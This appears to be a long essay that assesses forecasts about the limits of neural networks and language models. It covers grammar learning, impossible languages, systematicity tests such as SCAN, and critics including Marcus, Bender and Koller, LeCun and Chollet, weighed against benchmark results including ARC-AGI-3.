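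If speakers produce sentences with fixed probabilities, a learner can also learn from how often sentences occur. Someone who has heard "ha" a million times but has never heard "ha ha ha" has good evidence that the longer string is not in the language. James Horning showed in 1969 that a broad class of grammars becomes learnable under an assumption of this kind. A language model also only has to predict English well, not identify it exactly. Like the capacity bounds for neural networks, Gold's theorem rules out a guarantee for every possible case, which does not imply failure on the languages people speak. The theorem also applies equally to children and networks, so by itself it is no reason to expect only the networks to fail.

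### Grammar learned from text

Researchers often test a model's grammar with minimal pairs, which are two sentences with one small difference that makes one of them ungrammatical. For example, "The keys to the cabinet are rusty" is correct, but "The keys to the cabinet is rusty" is not. The model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would fail this pair, because "cabinet" is singular. BLiMP, a collection from 2020, contains 67,000 pairs that cover many parts of English grammar. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, passed about 80 per cent of them, while individual people gave the expected answer on about 89 per cent. Today's much larger models rarely make grammatical mistakes in ordinary English.

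Models trained only to predict text seem unable to say reliably whether a sentence is grammatical, even when their probabilities distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, points out that children also learn to speak long before they can make such judgements. Being unable to make them is therefore weak evidence that a speaker or a model has not learned grammar.

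Futrell and Mahowald also describe a more direct test of Chomsky's example. In 2018 Thomas McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, to turn statements into questions. The networks learned a rule based on word order. In 2025 Kabir Ahuja and colleagues used the same data but trained networks to predict text, and these learned the rule based on phrases. Neither group had built a grammar into the networks, so the second result shows that a learner can prefer the right rule without an innate grammar, contrary to the assumption in step 4. However, the sentences came from a small artificial fragment of English, so the experiment does not reproduce a child's situation.

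The prediction that statistical learners could not acquire grammar from text has failed. Its failure does not show how children acquire grammar, or settle the separate dispute over whether models learn meaning. Futrell and Mahowald accept that language models do not replace linguistic theories, which they consider the best available description of what speakers know.

### Learning from as many words as a child hears

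Step 2 of Chomsky's argument is still a serious reply to anyone who cites large language models against it. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) estimate that a person needs roughly 10 million to 100 million words of language. Developers routinely train large models on trillions of words, at least ten thousand times as many.

Since 2023 the BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to train language models on no more than 10 million or 100 million words. Jill Gilkerson and colleagues estimated in 2017 that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year. At those rates a child takes one and a half to five years to hear 10 million words, and at least fourteen years to hear 100 million. Children know most of the grammar of their language by about five, so the 10-million-word limit is the fairer comparison.

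*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which covers the first round, attributes the most consistent gains to changes in network design and training objectives, careful preparation of the text, and searches for better settings. The winning systems scored higher on the challenge's tests than some models trained on trillions of words. Griffiths and colleagues still find models trained on human amounts of text less linguistically impressive than the large models. Both can be true, because choosing the better of two sentences is much easier than holding a conversation.

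The comparison with children is unfair in both directions. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39 per cent of the first round's text was the kind a child might encounter, and the rest came from sources such as Wikipedia. The 2025 rules allowed a model to go through its text ten times, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports. But children can see what people are talking about and get answers when they speak. The second round allowed training on images as well as text, but no entry in that track did better than the organisers' own baseline models. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) concludes that combining vision with language learning is still a significant challenge for current designs. Most of this work has been on English, though *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announced a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

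We don't yet know whether a general-purpose learner can acquire a five-year-old's command of language from a five-year-old's experience. If one did, step 4 would lose most of its support. If researchers keep failing to build one, that would suggest that children have better biases than current networks, but those biases might be useful for much more than language.

### Impossible languages

In 2023 Chomsky, the linguist Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull objected in the *New York Times* that language models learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". An impossible language is one with rules that children could not acquire naturally, such as placing the word for "not" by counting words from the start of the sentence. If models learned such languages as easily as English, their success with English would do little to explain why human languages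 have the form they do.

In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this claim by training the small version of GPT-2 from scratch on BabyLM text and on altered versions of it. They trained five models for each language, each from a different random starting point, and measured perplexity on 10,000 test sentences. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

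| Change to English | Result |
|---|---|
| Put each sentence in a new random order | Highest perplexity |
| Rearrange all sentences of the same length in the same way | Next highest |
| Rearrange words within groups of 3, 5 or 10 | Lower, especially for groups of 3 |
| Reverse all or part of each sentence | Slightly worse than the comparison language closest to English |
| Put the marker for a singular or plural verb four words after the verb | Very slightly worse than putting it straight after the verb |

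The result for random order is weak evidence, because even a perfect learner could not predict a random order. The other changes are more informative. If a fixed procedure can turn each altered sentence back into English, a perfect learner could predict the altered sentences as well overall as the originals. GPT-2 still did worse on them, so they were harder for it to learn.

The counting rule is closest to what linguists usually mean by an impossible language, so Kallini and colleagues also measured surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave the marker. A probability of 1/8 gives a surprisal of 3 bits. Average surprisal was lowest when the marker came straight after the verb, as in English, but the models also learned to predict it four words later, as the counting rule requires.

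The researchers suspect that GPT-2 favours languages in which words that help predict each other are close together. Human languages tend to have this property, but favouring it is not the same as favouring rules about phrases. Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that the experiment had not compared impossible languages with ones whose rules depend on phrases, the comparison that matters for Chomsky's theory. Bowers and Mitchell argue in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) that models often learn impossible languages as well as real ones, and that the impossible languages that are harder to learn are just more complex or random. Futrell and Mahowald, who both worked on the 2024 experiment, reply that every impossible variant it tested was harder to learn than English.

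Tests on other languages gave less support for a human-like boundary between possible and impossible languages. *Anything Goes?* (2025) reports experiments with GPT-2 on 12 languages from four families. The model mostly distinguished a real language from its own impossible variants, but its results did not separate all the real languages from all the impossible ones. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) reports that real languages and their altered versions were about equally easy to learn, and models often did better on the altered version.

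The 2023 claim of "equal facility" was too strong, because GPT-2 learned English more easily than any of the altered versions in the 2024 experiment. A weaker claim, that these models do not draw the line between possible and impossible languages where people do, fits the evidence much better. It is harder to say what people can learn. In a 2003 study by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, adults learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian, although the two had different effects on activity in the brain's language areas. But Chomsky's theory concerns children learning a first language, and it would be unethical to raise a child on an impossible one.

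### The past-tense debate

In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland described a network that turned verb stems into past tenses, for example "walk" into "walked" and "sing" into "sang". They gave it no rule for adding "-ed". During training it produced some irregular forms correctly, then made mistakes such as "goed", and later recovered, as children often do. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a child might learn the past tense without learning a rule.

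Pinker and Prince replied in 1988 that the network did not learn the past tense properly. It sometimes gave bizarre answers, such as "membled" as the past tense of "mail". Its childlike mistakes depended on Rumelhart and McClelland training it first on ten common verbs, mostly irregular, and then adding 410 others at once, mostly regular. Pinker and Prince also argued that people can add "-ed" to any new verb, however strange it sounds, and took this as evidence that people have a rule. The network, they argued, relied instead on similarity to verbs in its training data.

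One can draw from Pinker and Prince's argument the prediction that a network without an explicit rule will keep failing on unfamiliar verbs. They might object that they were criticising one model and defending an explanation of what children do. The prediction also assumes that the failures came from the lack of a rule and not from other features of the network. Rumelhart and McClelland's network had only one layer of adjustable weights, and it represented each word by overlapping groups of three sounds, called Wickelphones. Futrell and Mahowald accept the criticism of Wickelphones, but point out that later researchers stopped using them.

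Kirov and Cotterell returned to the problem with a newer kind of network in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018). They concluded that it avoided most of the 1988 criticisms without simplifying the task. This result refutes the prediction drawn from those criticisms, but it is weaker evidence about how children learn. In 2020, Kate McCurdy and colleagues asked German speakers and similar networks to form plurals of invented nouns. German has several plural endings, none of which is used for a majority of nouns. The networks extended the most common ending to new words, but did not reproduce the variety of people's answers or their use of rarer endings for unusual-sounding words. A network can therefore learn to inflect words well without doing it the way people do.

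### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was more general. It concerned systematicity, the property that whoever can think or understand one combination of concepts can also handle its recombinations. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, give the example that anyone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understands "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". One can set out the argument like this:

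1. Human thought is systematic, and a theory of the mind should explain why.
2. A symbol system explains it, because the system represents the sentence with separate symbols for Ann, Bill, Claire and introducing, and can put the same symbols in another order.
3. A network can represent the whole sentence without representing its parts, so nothing in its design guarantees that it can represent the rearranged one.
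4. If a network is not systematic, it is a poor model of the mind. If it is systematic because it implements a symbol system, the symbols provide the explanation and the network only shows how a brain might run them.

Suppose a language has only four sentences: "Ann sees Ann", "Ann sees Bill", "Bill sees Ann" and "Bill sees Bill". A machine could store all four in a list and use them perfectly. But the list would not explain why every speaker knows exactly these four, since deleting any entry would leave the others unchanged. A system with symbols for Ann, Bill and seeing can form all four once it can put either name on either side of the verb.

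Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed only that networks are not automatically systematic. They allowed that a network could behave systematically by implementing a symbol system, so they would object strongly to being read as predicting that networks trained on some combinations will fail on others. Even Paul Smolensky, one of their main opponents, agreed that getting systematicity from a network took considerable ingenuity.

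### Testing recombination

Lake and Baroni (2017) tested the prediction in *Generalization without Systematicity*, using a miniature language called SCAN. Its 13 words form 20,910 commands, each of which stands for a sequence of actions. For example, "jump twice" means JUMP JUMP. They trained 180 versions of recurrent networks and tested them on new commands.

| Training | Test | Best average accuracy |
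|---|---|---|
| A random 80 per cent of commands | The remaining commands | 99.8% |
| "Turn left" only on its own, with other verbs in combinations | "Turn left" in combinations | 90.3% |
| Commands that need up to 22 actions | Commands that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Jump" only on its own, with other verbs in combinations | "Jump" in combinations | 1.2% |

The networks did far better with "turn left" because other commands also make the agent turn left. "Walk left", for example, means turning left and then walking, so turning left appeared in many training sequences. The action for "jump" appeared only by itself. After training on 8 different combinations with "jump", a network got 38.3 per cent of the others right, and after 32 it got 88.4 per cent. A person who knows "run", "run twice" and "jump" would not need those examples to understand "jump twice".

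SCAN was good evidence about the networks of 2017, but it did not establish a permanent limit. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues scored at least 99 per cent on every version of SCAN, including the longer sequences, by giving a large language model 14 examples that showed how to break commands into simpler ones. This shows that a neural network could apply systematic rules to new combinations, but not that it discovered the rules by itself, since people had supplied the method of breaking commands down and SCAN had been public for years.

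Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tried to train a network directly for systematicity. They gave it a long series of tiny invented languages. In each, a few examples showed which words stood for coloured discs and which were instructions to repeat or rearrange them. The network then had to interpret a new phrase. If "dax" means a red disc and "blicket" means "three times", then "dax blicket" means three red discs. The meanings kept changing, so memorising them did not help. Lake and Baroni compared the network with people on the same kind of task and concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

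Goodale and Mascarenhas then tested the version that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. They kept the same example phrases, replaced the test phrase with 100 random alternatives, and varied which words stood for which colours. The network was always right on 51 phrases, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. It could learn a word that meant "repeat" any number of times from two to eight, the lengths it had seen in training, but failed when the word meant nine times or once. On one phrase, its accuracy was 62 per cent when the colour it had to use in a new combination was green, and 16 per cent when that colour was yellow.

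These results show that the network had learned something narrower than general rules. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better on the new tests, but did not give them to people. Lake and Baroni's network was also small and trained for a single task, so we cannot infer from its failures how systematic a large language model can be. GPT-4 scored only 58 per cent on Lake and Baroni's task, but it dates from 2023 and newer models may do much better.

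Griffiths, Lake and colleagues report that current language models handle unfamiliar combinations well, but they still find a gap between networks and people. For example, misspellings or unusual capitalization can change how a model responds to a dangerous request. They add that people are not perfectly systematic either, since their beliefs about the world can distort their judgement of whether an argument is logically valid.

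### Have networks learned symbols?

A defender of symbolic theories can still reply that large networks succeed because they have learned something like symbols. In an experiment that bears on this reply, Kallini and colleagues ran a trained network on a sentence with a singular subject and replaced some of the network's internal values with those from the same sentence with a plural subject. The network then predicted a plural verb marker if the replaced values were at the subject in early layers, or at the position just before the marker in later layers. The network therefore kept information about grammatical number that researchers could separate from the rest of the sentence and trace through its calculations. Keeping such information is one thing a symbol might do, but it is much less than the complete symbolic structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn described.

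Futrell and Mahowald say it would be a striking victory for Chomsky's tradition if networks turned out to have learned the formal structures linguists proposed. They see the success of language models as better evidence for the rival tradition, which expected people to learn language from patterns of use. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that symbols may describe the problem a mind or network has to solve, while neural networks describe how the problem gets solved. They also note that people used symbolic systems, such as grammar and programming languages, to produce the text and code that models learn from.

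Fodor and Pylyshyn asked why human minds are always systematic, and Goodale and Mascarenhas are right that good performance by a network does not alone answer that question. But Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument cannot be used to predict what networks will be unable to do, because it allows a network to perform any systematic task by implementing a symbol system.

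## Do large language models lack an idea that scale cannot supply?

Since about 2012, several critics have made a bolder claim than Fodor and Pylyshyn's, that current AI lacks a particular idea and that more data and computation will not supply it. They disagree about what is missing. The physicist David Deutsch thinks it is a theory of how people create explanations, and Gary Marcus thinks it is symbols. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on text has no link between words and the world. François Chollet, a former Google AI researcher, thinks AI lacks the ability to learn new skills efficiently, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks it lacks a model of how the physical world behaves. Language models now easily do many of the things these critics said they could not, but their broader claims are harder to test.

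### Deutsch's missing theory of knowledge

In *Creative blocks*, an essay of 2012, Deutsch argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities, must be possible, but that six decades of research had made no progress towards it. One can set out his reasoning in five steps:

1. The laws of physics allow a computer to simulate any physical object, including a brain, so some program would be an AGI.
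2. People differ from all other known physical systems because they create new explanations.
3. People do not derive explanations from observations. As the philosopher Karl Popper held, they guess, and then use observations to test the guesses.
4. AI researchers try to derive knowledge from data or to reward the right behaviour, which is not how explanations arise.
5. So AGI has to wait for a breakthrough in philosophy that explains how brains create explanations.

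Deutsch supported the last step by comparing two programs. A customer can completely specify a program that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit by listing the right output for every input. This method does not work for a program meant to produce a new explanation of dark matter, because any explanation on the list would already exist.

This shows that nobody can specify creativity by listing its products. But a developer does not need such a list if there is some way to recognise a good product. For example, a proof checker can verify a correct proof that nobody has seen before, and developers can use it to train a network to find more. Natural selection is also a counterexample to step 5, because it produced human brains without any theory of knowledge. Deutsch could answer that evolution took a very long time, but that would make his breakthrough a possible short cut rather than a requirement.

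Apart from creating explanations, Deutsch named no task that current methods would fail, so his claim is hard to score. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its model GPT-5.6 Sol has solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as the cycle double cover conjecture. No breakthrough in philosophy preceded this, but Deutsch might reply that a proof is not the kind of explanation he meant, and nobody has yet shown an AI system producing an accepted new theory of something like dark matter. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch still argued from Popper and called for an AGI to be left free to make its own conjectures.

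### Marcus on symbols

Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, listed ten limits of the neural networks of the time and traced many of them to one cause. He argued that networks did well on cases close to their training examples but could not go beyond them. His clearest evidence was a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to copy binary numbers, with one input and one output for each digit, using only even numbers. The networks copied other even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one, answering 14 when given 15, for example.

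In binary, 15 is 1111 and 14 is 1110. Every even number ends in 0, so the output for the last digit never had to switch on during training, and what the other outputs had learned about copying did not carry over to it. Adding more units or layers made no difference. A person sees the rule "the output equals the input" and applies it to any number. Marcus concluded that AI needs symbols that can stand for anything, like the x in algebra. However, the training examples fit the rule "copy every digit but the last and write 0" equally well. The experiment shows that these networks lacked a bias towards the simpler rule, and building in symbols may not be the only way to provide one.

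Marcus also wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a definition. A person who is told that a "schmister" is a sister aged between 10 and 21 can immediately work out whether they have one. He thought common-sense questions were essentially outside deep learning's scope, such as whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. He added that no training set would tell us how to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes.

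Large language models can now do all of this, and can use "schmister" correctly after reading one definition, without any change to their parameters. Marcus had assumed that a network would need many training examples for each new concept. He considered training on unlabelled data, such as predicting the next frame of a film, but did not expect it to solve these problems by itself. Predicting the next word applies the same idea to text, and it turned out to solve several of them. Marcus had qualified most of his ten limits with "thus far", so he did not claim that they were permanent.

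OpenAI researchers had found that language models predicted text better, in a regular way, as they grew and received more data. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay for the magazine *Nautilus*, Marcus objected that this regularity was only an observation and might not last, and that predicting words is not the same as comprehension. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to continue a story about someone who pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 wrote "drink it. You are now dead." Marcus also cited a 2021 competition in NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best neural network by about three to one.

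The essay suggested that deep learning might already be approaching diminishing returns. A year later OpenAI released GPT-4, which was much better at questions like the one about juice, and models have kept improving since. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus said that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. It did argue this, but a sensible reader in 2022 would also have taken it to mean that progress would slow soon. Marcus had written in 2018 that deep learning might be approaching a wall, and had said much the same in 2012. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* describes a talk in October 2025 in which he argued that the benefits of scaling had already begun to fade.

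Marcus had better evidence for his claims about reliability. The 2022 essay begins with Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years. Six years later, Marcus pointed out that it had not replaced a single radiologist. Language models also still state falsehoods confidently, which matters much more in medicine than in sorting holiday photographs.

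### Bender and Koller on meaning

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a language model cannot learn meaning, however much text it sees. They defined meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is an intent that a speaker can use e to communicate. "Open the window!" might be paired with the wish that the listener open a particular window. They defined a language model as any system trained only to predict strings of text. Because its training data contain expressions but not intents, they reasoned, it cannot learn the relation between them.

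They illustrated this with a story in which two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies, although it has never seen the islands. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well, and when A describes a catapult for coconuts, it can reply plausibly with "Cool idea, great job!" But when a bear attacks A and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has no useful answer, because it does not know what the words refer to.

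Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. One answer was to strap the sticks to your chest and run away, and another was to punch the bear with a stick and then run to the store. They also asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". Four of the five completions gave a number (seven, six, ten and five), and the fifth gave none. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only on text prediction.

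This is an unusually clear prediction, and it was already false when they presented the paper in July 2020. In May OpenAI had described GPT-3, which it had trained only to predict text. When the prompt included some worked examples, GPT-3 correctly answered every two-digit addition problem in OpenAI's test. Later models also give sensible advice about the bear.

Bender and Koller had assumed that a system without meaning could keep giving good answers only by memorising an endless list of them. Chomsky made a similar assumption about statistical models in 1957. But text contains enough arithmetic for a network to learn a procedure that works for sums it has never seen, whether or not it in any sense knows what "three" refers to. Bender and Koller came close to this point with a second thought experiment, in which a model reads all the Java code on GitHub but never sees a program run. They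 conceded that this code includes tests that pair inputs with correct outputs, though they thought a learner would need its developers' help to interpret them.

Their general claim is much harder to refute. They noted that systems trained without paired translations might one day translate as well as systems trained with them, and wrote that this would mean accurate translation does not require understanding. By the same reasoning, no level of performance could show that a text-only system understands. They also exempted systems that learn from photographs, people's reactions or labelled relations between sentences. Developers now train most leading models on images, human ratings and the results of running code, so the argument no longer applies to them. It could be correct about text-only systems without limiting what current models can do.

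### LeCun on world models

LeCun helped invent modern neural networks, and he does not think they need built-in symbols. He objects to training them mainly on text and having them generate one word after another. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system built around a world model, a network that takes the current state of the world and a possible action and predicts the next state. The system could try out plans in the model before acting. It would learn mostly from video and other sensory data and predict the important features of what happens next rather than every pixel.

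He later supported this with a calculation. A child of four has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. If two million nerve fibres from the eyes each carry about 10 bytes a second, the child has received roughly 10¹⁵ bytes. A large language model in 2024 was trained on about 10¹³ bytes of text, a hundredth as much. But the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much can be learned, because one second of video usually looks much like the next. LeCun sees that redundancy as an advantage, because it gives a network something to predict. The comparison shows that children have a large source of data that text-trained models lack, but it does not show that the models need that data.

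In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun gave the example of pushing a table with an object on it. The object moves with the table. He believed that no text in the world explains this, so even a vastly larger successor to GPT-3 would never learn it from text. By 2023 language models were correctly answering that the object moves. As with Cyc and the broken window, text can contain indirect evidence. Someone who reads many stories about trays, carts and ships has plenty of reason to think that things move with whatever they rest on.

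### Do errors accumulate?

LeCun has also argued in talks since 2023 that language models are doomed because their mistakes add up. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and each depends on the ones before it. Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer off course. If this probability is the same for every token and independent of what came before, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

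(1 − e)ⁿ

For e = 0.01 and n = 1,000, the probability of a correct answer is about 0.00004, or one in 23,000. The model would need an error rate below about 0.0007 to have an even chance of answering correctly.

The formula is correct, but it treats every error as permanent. Suppose instead that the model notices and repairs an existing error with probability r at each token. After many tokens, the chance that the answer contains no unrepaired error settles at

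r / (r + e)

With e = 0.01 as before and r = 0.1, this is about 91 per cent, and it stays there however long the answer gets.

The conclusion also fails if errors are not independent. A model might get a fifth of the tokens wrong on one question in twenty, because those questions are too hard for it, and none wrong on the others. Its average error rate would still be 0.01 (0.05 × 0.2), but 95 per cent of its answers would be perfect.

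Checking answers also helps. If a model solves a problem only 5 per cent of the time but a program can recognise a correct solution, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent. The accumulation argument is strongest for long tasks with steps that nobody can check or undo, such as sending an email or driving a car.

### Chollet and the ARC tests

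Chollet began from a different complaint, that AI researchers measured skill and called it intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account how varied and unfamiliar the tasks are and how much knowledge and experience the system already had. If two people with the same background become equally good at a card game, one after ten games and the other after ten thousand, the first is more intelligent by this definition. A developer can make a program skilled by giving it enormous amounts of practice, but its score will then be little evidence of how it would handle something new.

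Chollet made the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to measure this ability. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. The puzzles use only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so people find them easy without special knowledge. Chollet wrote in 2019 that no existing machine-learning technique, including deep learning, seemed able to tackle them. He later co-founded ARC Prize, which runs the tests and has released two harder versions.

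| Test | Early results | Later results |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024 | OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with far more computation |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Low single figures | The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%. Commercial models, with no limit on computation, scored more than twice that |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Under 1% | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% in September, depending on the test set-up |

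Each version of ARC remained difficult for AI systems for less time than the one before. Some writers still treated the current scores as confirmation of a theory. In March, *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argued that networks' persistent difficulty with ARC was to be expected, because nothing in their design guarantees systematicity. In June, three months before Astra's results, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cited the 24 per cent result and argued that a system could know more than an educated adult and still perform near the bottom of the scale on the kind of reasoning ARC tests. It also raised the opposite worry, that ARC might measure skill at one kind of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

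### Why Astra has two scores

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games with no instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what the goal is, then reach the goal. The score depends on both success and the number of actions taken. A model plays through a harness, a program that shows it the game and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses.

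The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes during a game. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra. It also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

Astra scored 62.7 per cent through the Standard harness at its maximum reasoning setting, for about $26,000. Through the Provider Adapter it scored 99.9 per cent for about $19,000, and 96.7 per cent even with reasoning set to "none". The adapter does not supply the rules of the games, so much of the 37-point shortfall in the Standard result probably came from poor memory rather than an inability to work the games out. OpenAI had reported in July that the same two features tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores.

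The Standard score is fairer for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the improvement was from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still very large. In *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, the software project Strands Agents claims that its own harness raised Opus 5 from 30.16 to 99.95 per cent, but this vendor figure is unverified. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, written after OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, still calls Astra's scores record-breaking and mentions no higher verified result.

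The Standard results also count against LeCun's formula. Between the "low" and "max" settings, Astra's score rose steadily from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent as it reasoned more. If errors simply accumulated with every token, more reasoning should have made it worse. (The "none" setting scored 35.2 per cent, which does not fit the pattern.)

Before the launch, ARC Prize had predicted that even an AI system that solved the games would need substantially more actions than people. It had tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions on each level as its human baseline. Astra, run at maximum reasoning through the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize acknowledged that its prediction had been wrong for the leading models.

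This is the most direct evidence against Chollet's expectations, because it concerns efficiency as well as skill. He could reply that his definition also counts what a system learned before the test, and Astra's developers trained it on far more data than any person could take in. Comparing costs gives yet another ranking. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that AI systems with similar accuracy on ARC tests could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. Whether Astra is more efficient than a person depends on whether one counts actions, money or prior experience.

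### Was it really scale?

The sceptics' best reply is that these successes did not come from scaling text prediction alone. GPT-4o scored about 5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, and a few months later o3 scored 75.7 per cent. OpenAI had also trained o3 with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's parameters to make successful outputs more likely, and had it reason at length before answering. Its training had included ARC's public practice puzzles. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model of that name to years of work on text-based training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Many current systems also search through alternative answers, run code and use proof-checking software.

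Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it "extraordinarily" vindicating that an OpenAI product builds and manipulates symbolic models of the world. ARC Prize found that Astra kept notes in a compact algebraic shorthand of its own, recording the objects in a game, their positions and the order of planned moves. In a separate set-up where it could run code, Astra wrote a maze solver and a program to track moving guards.

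He deserves part of the credit he claims. In 2022 he recommended combining neural networks with symbolic software, and a model that writes and runs programs fits that description. But he had also argued that deep learning would struggle to handle symbols without a different kind of design. Astra apparently acquired its symbolic shorthand largely through training, not because its developers built it in by hand.

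The reply also does not work for several of the original examples. GPT-3 learned to add from text prediction alone, and the first models to answer the question about the pushed table had little training beyond text prediction and some instruction following. But the evidence suggests that text prediction alone was not enough for harder tasks at any scale tried so far. Nobody has tested what it would achieve with all the computation developers now use for other kinds of training.

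Even if scaling text prediction was not enough, AI did not necessarily lack a fundamental idea. Reinforcement learning and search are decades old, and developers added them to language models without a new theory of knowledge, meaning or intelligence. People who predicted in 2020 that larger text predictors would be enough were probably wrong, as were those who predicted that deep learning would stall until someone found a new principle.

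### What the critics expect now

| Critic | Examples that failed | Claim that remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Deutsch | None specific enough to test | AGI requires a new theory of how people create explanations |
| Marcus | "Schmister", the pin and the carrot | Networks will be unreliable in unfamiliar situations unless combined with explicit symbols |
| Bender and Koller | "Three plus five equals", the bear | A system cannot learn meaning, as they define it, from text alone |
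| LeCun | The object on the pushed table | Human-level intelligence requires a world model learned largely from sensory data |
| Chollet | ARC puzzles, action efficiency | No current system can learn everything a person can as efficiently as a person |

The claims in the last column could all be true. But the critics chose their examples because they thought the claims implied them, and each failed prediction makes that implication more doubtful. Someone who accepts LeCun's thesis today has less reason than in 2022 to infer from it that the next model will fail at a particular task.

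The French magazine *Alliancy* reported in September 2026 that LeCun still does not consider large language models a viable path to human-level intelligence. The slower progress of household robots fits his view, but a shortage of robot training data could also explain it.

ARC Prize's report on Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication, calls the model a step change but does not claim that it is AGI. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world often has neither. It is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each gain helps produce the next. This implies a forecast that current models will do badly on at least one such test that people can pass.

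Marcus expects Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world and to do best where a computer can check the answer. He regards the robustness of its symbolic models as the key unknown. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered Musk a bet against his forecast that AGI would arrive by 2029, but Musk did not accept. Marcus later made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks they chose for AI systems. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. Brundage comes out ahead on average only if the chance of success is above 20/22, or about 91 per cent, so Marcus could find the bet attractive even if he thought success more likely than not.

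## Which forecasts held up, and did they rest on theory?

The failures described so far would prove little about theories of intelligence if other AI forecasts had failed just as often. Many others did fail, and both experts and non-experts who predicted a date for human-level AI have mostly done no better than guessing. Forecasts that extended measured trends in computing speed, and in how well larger language models predict text, were much more accurate. But drawing conclusions about intelligence from a trend in computing speed requires a theory that connects the two.

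### Dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined the 95 predictions with timelines in the database of 257. With dates after 2100 excluded, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' dates and 27 for non-experts'. The dates showed no sign of converging over time, and Armstrong and colleagues found little difference between the predictions that had already failed and those still open.

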